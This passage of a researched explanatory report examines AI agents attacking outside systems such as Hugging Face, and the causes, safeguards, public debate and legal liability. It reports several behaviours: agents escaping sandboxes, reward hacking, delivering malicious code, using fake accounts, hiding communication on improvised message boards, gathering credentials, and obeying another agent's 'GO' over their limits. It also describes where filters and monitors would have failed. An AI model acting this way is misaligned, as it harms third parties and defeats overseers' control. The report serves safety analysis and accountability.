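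The cooperation between agents also came partly from training. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases, agents in training began using improvised channels when that tool was switched off. OpenAI reports that in one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. The research model had also been in training while agents were using an earlier version of the message board, so it may have learned that such boards exist and are worth looking for.

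### Anthropic's search for a cause

Anthropic found no single root cause of biased reasoning. An AI classifier flagged mild forms of it in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 per cent late. In the most common form, the model broke a rule, reasoning that the tests would not check it. The rate did not rise during training in any of the five models examined, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its training tasks did not directly encourage biased reasoning.

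This is less reassuring than it sounds because the flagged cases were much milder than what happened in the incidents, and Anthropic is unsure how closely the two are related. A few tasks could also reward the habit even as its overall rate falls.

Anthropic did find the specific excuse from the incidents, that reckless or dishonest acts are acceptable because nothing is real, in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had a fault that made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model paid with a colleague's credit card and reasoned that this was fine because it was in a sandbox, as it in fact was. Anthropic suggests that its models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. A model could learn that assumption without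 the excuse becoming more common during training.

The two companies' findings are compatible because the companies studied different models and counted different things. OpenAI counted cheating and probing, while Anthropic counted the arguments that models used to justify themselves. Anthropic also suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to leave sandboxes more than others.

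### The training that Anthropic left out

Anthropic also uses training tasks meant to teach a model when to stop. In one kind, researchers make an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. This reverses the incentive in the copying example.

Early versions of these tasks existed when Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but the company worried that they made the model lazy. It trained one model with the tasks and one without. The model trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that model. The company now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness.

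The second version was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the alignment tasks. A later experiment comes closer to doing so. Researchers took a copy of the model from midway through its training and continued training it with a wider set of alignment tasks. They then scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 on scenarios the model had not trained on. The midway copy averaged 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and the copy trained with the wider set averaged 2.8. The score improved about twice as much with the wider set as it did in the finished model, although the test used only 12 scenarios.

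Whether such training works outside the test depends partly on what it teaches. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a quite different test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test, but not on separate audits.

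A developer who trained a model on copies of the July incidents might therefore get a model that behaves well in hacking exercises with missing flags but badly elsewhere. Anthropic's held-out result is more encouraging, but many of the test scenarios were still hacking exercises or similar tasks, and all were simulated.

### Are newer models safer?

If attacking outsiders simply came with greater ability, each more capable model should behave worse. This looked plausible between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. It also fits the results of AISI's 100 invented exercises, in which each newer OpenAI model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider more often than the last.

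Anthropic's later models do not follow the pattern. The table combines two of Anthropic's tests with the exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran. In Anthropic's first test, the only solution to a hacking exercise was outside the permitted scope. Its second test used ordinary programming and data tasks that an agent could not complete without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape | Tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's exercises |
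|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | not tested |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | not tested |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is the clear outlier in both sets of hacking exercises, as it was in Anthropic's October replays of the AISI incident. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did much better in every column. Yet Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, are better at hacking than any other models it has released. So a model can become better at hacking while becoming less inclined to attack outsiders, which is hard to explain if the ability inevitably produces the inclination.

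In the first column, the improvement is less impressive against older models, since Mythos 5.1's 33 per cent is higher than the 21 per cent for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have lacked the skill to do some of the harmful things. Anthropic also cautions against reading much into the exact order, because an AI auditor ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the claim that newer models are safer is best supported by comparing Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.

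Developers may also struggle to notice a bad model in time. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that it behaved roughly like Opus 4.8. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 then tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing its greater uncertainty after the incidents.

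### Better behaved, or better at spotting a test?

The newer Claude models may have done better partly because they recognised that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about this. Anthropic suggests that better training contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out test awareness. These positions are close, since AISI doesn't deny that training helped and says only that its results cannot separate the two explanations.

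AISI has good reason to be cautious. Mythos 5 rarely wrote that it might be in an alignment test, but the newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often. The newest one tested, Opus 5.5, never attacked. After reading its transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues thought that test awareness might partly explain why it didn't.

However, awareness of being tested would have to be almost universal to explain the whole improvement. Suppose that Opus 5 is as dangerous as Mythos 5 when it suspects nothing, attacking 60 per cent of the time, and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of its runs, its overall attack rate is 0.6 × (1 − *s*). For this to equal the observed 1 per cent, *s* would have to be about 98 per cent. For Mythos 5.1, *s* would have to be 99.5 per cent.

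Some real improvement therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain. If Opus 5's attack rate when it suspects nothing had fallen only to 10 per cent, suspicion in 90 per cent of runs would produce the same result.

When AISI restarted the attack on the volunteer's project partway through, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued it, although they almost never carried out such an attack in the 100 exercises. If better training explains their restraint in the exercises, it apparently did less to make them stop an attack already under way. Test awareness could also explain that restraint, but only if the models were less suspicious in the re-runs or less affected by their suspicions.

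In Anthropic's own hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had written that their surroundings were simulated. They concluded this less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do harm once they had. Awareness of the simulation may therefore have made the newer models look worse than they are.

### What the safeguards would have stopped

After the July attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its light research instructions with a product's instructions and supporting software. OpenAI names the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, its programming agent, in another.

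This fall is substantial, and it came from changing what surrounds the model. The comparison does not show whether the instructions or the software contributed more. The ratio also does not show how often attacks still happen. To use invented figures, a drop from 50 attacks in 100 runs to one in 200 and a drop from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 are both 100-fold.

OpenAI also tested runs from the Hugging Face attack and found that its reviewing model, which checks actions that need extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company's newer monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

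Anthropic tested three safeguards on the records of its first three incidents. The cyber filter blocks hacking requests and actions in Anthropic's public models. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's programming agent, reviews actions one at a time and blocks those that look dangerous. The offline monitor checks records afterwards for serious misconduct.

| Incident | Cyber filter | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
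|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, malicious package | Would have stopped it | 66% | Would probably have missed it |
| Opus 4.7, company with a similar name | Would have stopped it | 55% | Would have flagged it |
| Internal research model | Would have stopped it | 7% | Would have flagged it |

The cyber filter performs best partly because it flags activity so indiscriminately. The instructions alone were enough to trigger it, since they described a hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic showed it only the agents' actions, it flagged more than 40 per cent of turns, and one flag is enough to end a session. The filter protects customers, but testers switch it off for hacking tests, so it does not protect strangers whom an agent might reach from one.

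Auto mode is more relevant to ordinary tasks because it is meant to catch actions the user would not have wanted. It refuses a single action and lets the agent continue, then prompts the user after three refusals in a row. It would have blocked only 7 per cent of the internal research model's actions and let the rest go ahead, which is a serious weakness. Anthropic thinks the attack may have looked too much like a normal hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

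The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. In October, Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in the similar case at AISI, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Anthropic has newer monitors that watch agents live and block sandbox escapes, and it found that these reliably catch such behaviour. But its September result shows that the claim "we monitor our models" can mean very different things.

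### A safer product around the same model

In the notation P(m, i, a, s), OpenAI's comparison keeps the model m the same and changes its instructions and surroundings. The large drop in attacks is therefore good evidence that the product is safer than the research set-up. It is also evidence that the product's additions can prevent attacks without removing the model's tendency to attack, because the same model attacks more than 100 times as often without them.

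People who defend the technology and people who fear it can therefore both cite this result accurately. The rate with the product's safeguards matters most to customers, but the rate without them matters to anyone a research model could reach. OpenAI acknowledges that training and testing often run without the safeguards its customers get, as was the case for the model that broke into the Australian Medicare site. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and it no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests.

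If a model stays within its limits because the product's instructions tell it to, one could say that it has a good disposition to follow rules and that the research set-up failed to supply them. That reading doesn't work for filters, because they act after the model has chosen what to do. When Anthropic restarted its models from the point where auto mode would have blocked them, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Auto mode would probably still have prevented harm in both cases.

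## Who is blamed: commentators and the law

Much of the public argument over blame took place in the last ten days of July 2026. OpenAI had admitted that its models broke into Hugging Face, but it did not publish its full report until a month later, and most commentators had little evidence beyond the two companies' statements. The later evidence supports some of the commentators' arguments better than others.

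### The case against the people

Many commentators blamed OpenAI's decisions. The blogger ndurner argued in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* that OpenAI had set the goal, supplied the tools, switched off guardrails and left a network path open. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes a similar argument from Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor. Buckley said people had designed a test that measured success by whether the model achieved an objective, and had then relaxed some of the normal security controls.

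Newport, in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness". He pointed out that agents in ExploitGym are built to get round network restrictions and break into servers. He also cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a warning about a "breakaway hacking incident". In his view, AI companies know that language models produce unpredictable plans, so they should be careful about letting software carry those plans out.

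This is a good argument for blaming OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the model itself is safe. If a model's plans are so unpredictable that only a careless company would let it act on them unsupervised, that unpredictability is a property of the model. One of Newport's readers replied similarly that an AI can be extremely dangerous without malicious intent if it pursues a goal narrowly and competently.

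Willison (2026) blamed AISI's set-up for the attacks in its tests. Two weeks earlier, he had written in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that the newest models will find a way to a goal if anyone leaves them a route, even by accident. His criticism of the testers depends on this claim about how the models tend to behave.

Loris Degioanni attributes much of agents' apparent autonomy to gaps in people's instructions, but he makes a similar assumption. He told Live Science that people set the goals but agents ultimately decide how to reach them, and he advised designing containment on the assumption that agents will try to get past their guardrails. Such containment would be unnecessary if agents only passed along what people put in.

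Other critics object to describing models in human terms. Eryk Salvaggio points out in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that "1,200 agents" means one model running 1,200 times. He compares the system to a pinball machine for words, whose engineers have to know how its levers interact. He worries that talk of a rogue intelligence hides the decisions of the people who built the system, removed its safeguards and didn't monitor it.

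Salvaggio is right about the copies, but this strengthens the case against the model. Nearly all of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one research model, so a bad tendency in that model could have affected hundreds of them. He makes much the same point when he writes that running 1,000 agents can mean making one mistake 1,000 times.

More than a year before the July incidents, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argued more generally against treating AI as "akin to a separate species". It compared AI to electricity and the internet, and added that calling AI normal does not understate its impact. The comparison does little to support the "only misuse" view, because faulty wiring can start a house fire without anyone misusing the electricity.

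### The word "rogue"

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes two experts who disagree about whether the agents went rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said they did not, because the system did what OpenAI had asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means a model developed malicious goals of its own.

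Both men reject the idea of a malicious machine, so they disagree less than it seems. Woodward's claim that the system did as it was asked is harder to defend, because the instructions limited agents to the specified vulnerability and Hobbhahn said hacking another company was definitely not an acceptable way to complete the task.

ndurner's essay borrows a clearer pair of terms from a commentator called prinz. The models were "means-misaligned", because they pursued the assigned goal by forbidden routes, but not "ends-misaligned", because they had no other goal. This made no difference to Hugging Face during the attack, but it matters for predicting what such an agent will do next. An agent that is only after test answers has no reason to continue once the test is over, while an agent with a goal of its own might.

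The essay also cites the researcher Herbie Bradley's argument that reward hacking does not imply "instrumental convergence". Instrumental convergence is the prediction that capable agents will seek resources, protect themselves and resist correction whatever their final goal. ndurner added that the OpenAI models had shown none of these behaviours.

That was a reasonable reading in July, but the August reports weaken it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Agents also rebuilt their message board after OpenAI's repairs wiped it, although OpenAI doesn't suggest that they did so to resist control. There is therefore fairly good evidence of resource-seeking but only slight evidence of self-protection.

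The label "unprompted" is also ambiguous. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* repeats AISI's use of the word to describe the deception in AISI's tests. AISI had prompted the agents to solve a hacking challenge, so the word can only mean that nobody asked them to deceive anyone.

Dana McKay of RMIT University also objected to "misaligned", calling the word a bit disingenuous because developers program models to overcome obstacles, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. But a model that learns to overcome obstacles and then overcomes one it should have respected is misaligned in the usual sense, and its developers are responsible for that.

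### What reward hacking explains

People who reject the word "rogue" often explain the behaviour as reward hacking instead. ndurner cites an example that OpenAI published in 2016, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, because the game gave points for hitting targets. On this account, the models in July were also maximising a score, and Hugging Face's servers were an obstacle to that.

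This explanation requires no malice, fits OpenAI's training records and helps engineers find where to look for a fix. But a problem can be old and well understood and still be dangerous, as metal fatigue is in an aircraft wing, so some people are wrong to conclude from the problem's familiarity that nothing alarming happened. The boat's habit was harmless because the game contained nothing to damage, but a similar habit is dangerous in an agent that can reach other people's computers.

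Understanding the cause reduces the danger if it leads to a fix. Bradley notes that developers had already solved smaller versions of the problem, such as models cheating on coding tests, and he expects them to patch each new form. OpenAI, however, says that reward hacks have become more complex as models have become more capable, even though it has invested heavily in finding and patching them.

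Both could be right if developers fix each trick only after it appears. How safe this approach is depends on how much damage a new trick does before anyone understands it. In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents first used the software store to leave messages.

Agents also tended to adopt each other's goals, so reward hacking was not the only cause. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

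The agent may have been there because it was pursuing a high score, but it continued because it accepted permission from another agent that had no authority to give it. A better scoring system might not stop an agent from accepting such permission. OpenAI says it is building separate training tasks to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

### Actions that "no human directed"

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". AISI similarly concluded from its own tests that harm may arise when capable agents exceed their authorised scope, not only when people deliberately misuse them. It also acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

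Alignment researchers tended to emphasise what the agents had done. Dwarkesh's *Ajeya Cotra* quotes Cotra, one of the outside investigators, as saying, "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." In his summary of the investigation with METR, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described "multi-day R&D efforts" to trick the scorer, but he also reported that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

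Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called the break-in the first cyberattack that AI had "conceived, designed, and executed", and said AI developers had long expected something like it. If so, that supports the view that the models have a real tendency to do such things, and makes OpenAI's precautions harder to excuse.

The law professor Kate Klonick gave one of the better replies to this side in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). She accepts that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, but objects to the policies that follow if everyone focuses on the machine's power. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Klonick would prefer compulsory incident reporting, independent audits of containment and clear liability for harm to outsiders.

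She has a point about the switch, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until a week after the main attack, and a company can't shut down an attack it hasn't noticed. But her conclusion that the models got out because "someone left the door open" fits AISI and Anthropic better than OpenAI. OpenAI says it had tested its sandbox, and its agents had to break out of it. The sandbox did have a weakness, which OpenAI had repaired only days earlier after agents had broken through it.

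### Who gains from each account

Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims, so that warnings about a technology also advertise its power. She thought OpenAI's disclosure was both an apology and an advertisement before the company's planned share listing. Heidy Khlaaf made a similar complaint in an interview summarised by the AI Now Institute, saying that talk of autonomy allowed OpenAI to escape responsibility while presenting its models as unstoppable.

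Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington a week after the disclosure to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model. This commercial interest doesn't mean the attack was a publicity stunt. Willison and Klonick both reject that idea, and Willison pointed out that Hugging Face would have had to be part of the conspiracy.

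A word like "misconfiguration" favors the developer, because it suggests an easily fixed mistake in the set-up and implies little about the product. Anthropic first explained its own incidents this way, but later concluded that its models were also at fault.

The commentators also have interests. Degioanni's company sells security software, and Hobbhahn and Cotra work for organisations that exist to study AI risks. Casey Newton's *A big week for AI denialism*, published in Platformer, criticised people for dismissing the attack. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Ignoring everyone with an interest would leave very few informed commentators.

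Claims that go against the speaker's interest are more useful. OpenAI made one when it admitted that its training had reinforced cheating, which gives a potential claimant evidence against the company. Marcus makes another in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, where he also expects more incidents of this type, although he is a long-standing critic of the AI industry with no reason to advertise OpenAI's models.

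Interests can also determine what evidence exists. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes complaints about the limits OpenAI set on the outside investigation. Greenblatt confirms that the agreement covered the agents' behaviour but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The independent evidence therefore covers the models in much more detail than the company's failings. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wider access for an initial eight weeks, including access to employees, who may share confidential information.

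### Criminal law and the missing intent

An AI agent cannot be a defendant because the law does not recognise it as a person. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* cites a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, that AI systems have no legal personality under English law and cannot themselves be liable for harm. A prosecutor therefore has to find a person or company with the required state of mind.

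Blame is simple to assign when somebody wanted the attack. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign intended to get into their victims' computers, so the fact that Claude did most of the work would not be a defence. The difficult cases are break-ins that nobody asked for.

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the British one is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The table compares four offences under these acts, as lawyers described them after the July incidents.

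| Offence | What the defendant must intend or know | Where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| US, section 1030(a)(2): obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | Nowhere |
| US, section 1030(a)(5)(B): causing damage | Intentional access without authorisation | For the damage |
| UK, section 1: unauthorised access | Intent to secure access, knowing that it is unauthorised | Nowhere |
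| UK, section 3: impairing a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | For the impairment |

In Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, Joe Patrice compared the American statute with OpenAI's announcement. In his reading, the models had entered protected computers without authorisation and taken information, and in a functional sense they had done so on purpose. But he asked whose intent this was, since OpenAI had not told the models to attack Hugging Face and had tried to contain them. He concluded that the company and its staff have a very good case that they are not criminally responsible.

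Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see more risk for the company. They argue that a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and a connection to outside networks. But in the provision they rely on, recklessness applies only to the damage. The access itself must still be intentional, so the prosecutor would have to persuade a court to treat the agent's purpose as the company's.

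In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI and how the case differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988, a program written by Robert Morris copied itself across university, government and military computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not directed each step the program took. One difference is that Morris deliberately released his program onto a network of other people's machines, while OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained.

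Cohen and colleagues cite a second precedent. In 2021, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage to a car. But Porsche also meant to access the car's system, so neither case settles what happens when a company did not intend any access.

In a more recent ruling, on 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court considered Amazon's complaint about a shopping agent that works for customers, made by the AI company Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court took "whoever" in the statute to mean a person, not a software tool, and found that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help.

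If courts applied this ruling to a case like Andrew Bird's, they would treat the user as the person who gained access, although he never intended to remove anyone from a waiting list. But it was preliminary, and the court left room for a different result if an agent is more autonomous or communicates directly with a website's servers. OpenAI's test agents had no customer, so there was no user to treat as the intruder.

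British law has a similar gap. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), the recklessness test in section 3 would not apply if the operator did not know that the agent would act against any outside system. This is despite the section defining "doing an act" to include causing an act to be done, which might otherwise cover setting an agent to work. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence in itself.

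Governments are under pressure to act anyway. In June, President Trump ordered the US attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI for illegal access, but the order did not change what prosecutors must prove. *The great misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there would "obviously be legal consequences" for the Medicare intrusion, according to The National's *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a taskforce will consider whether OpenAI broke the law and whether the law is adequate. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that Australia should prosecute.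 The lawyer Blaine Hattie told the same publication that intent or knowledge would be very difficult to prove if an agent acted in ways its operator did not direct or foresee.

### Negligence and defective products

Civil claims are more promising because many do not require anyone to have intended the break-in. In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused its losses.

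UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considers how such a claim might go in England. OpenAI might not have been negligent if the flaw in its software was not reasonably evident and nobody could have foreseen the attack. That defence seems weaker because OpenAI itself reported that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission.

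A warning had also been published. seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points out that the ExploitGym paper appeared in May and had authors from OpenAI. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them (43 per cent) did not count because the model had used a vulnerability other than the assigned one. Using a different flaw in the same target is much less serious than attacking another company, but it was evidence that models depart from the assigned method when another one works.

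Evidence of this kind supports both sides of the dispute over blame. It shows a tendency in the models, and the better known that tendency becomes, the less excuse a developer has for not guarding against it. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers expect the next company in OpenAI's position to find it harder to claim it didn't know.

Product liability law would have done little for Hugging Face, because both the British statute and a new EU directive protect only consumers. The British statute also excludes software. The EU directive covers software, including AI placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and helps claimants obtain evidence, but they must still prove that the product was defective. The research model that did most of the damage was also not on sale.

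In AISI's case, Lowenstein Sandler suggests breach of contract may be the most immediate basis for a claim. GitHub confirmed that the agent's activity violated its terms of service, and a contract claim would not require proof that anyone at AISI intended an attack.

### Keepers of dangerous things

English law also has an old rule about things that escape. In the 1860s, water from a mill owner's new reservoir ran through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner did not know that the shafts connected the two, but the courts held him liable in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Under the rule, a person who brings onto his land anything "likely to do mischief if it escapes" is liable for the damage if it does escape, even if he was not careless.

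A post on the UK Human Rights Blog suggests that an AI agent that can conspire with others fits the wording of Rylands v Fletcher, which imposes strict liability for things "likely to do mischief" if they escape. But later courts have limited the rule to isolated escapes from land and require the type of harm to have been foreseeable. The post expresses doubt that judges will extend the rule to AI, because ordinary negligence probably covers most of the reported incidents.

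The common law has traditionally treated wild animals in a similar way. Someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for the injuries it causes, however carefully he built the cage, and a court does not need to decide whether the tiger meant any harm. The law is stricter about tigers than about rabbits because tigers are dangerous, so holding the keeper liable does not imply that the tiger was safe.

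Similarly, one could hold OpenAI responsible and still accept that its research model was hazardous. Developers arguably have less excuse than a tiger's keeper, who did not give the animal its instincts, because OpenAI's training rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the attack.

This also complicates Khlaaf's complaint that talk of autonomy lets companies escape blame. In a criminal trial, a company might benefit from arguing that its agent acted in ways nobody directed. In a negligence case, the same argument could hurt it, because a company that knows its agents may act without direction has more reason to contain them.
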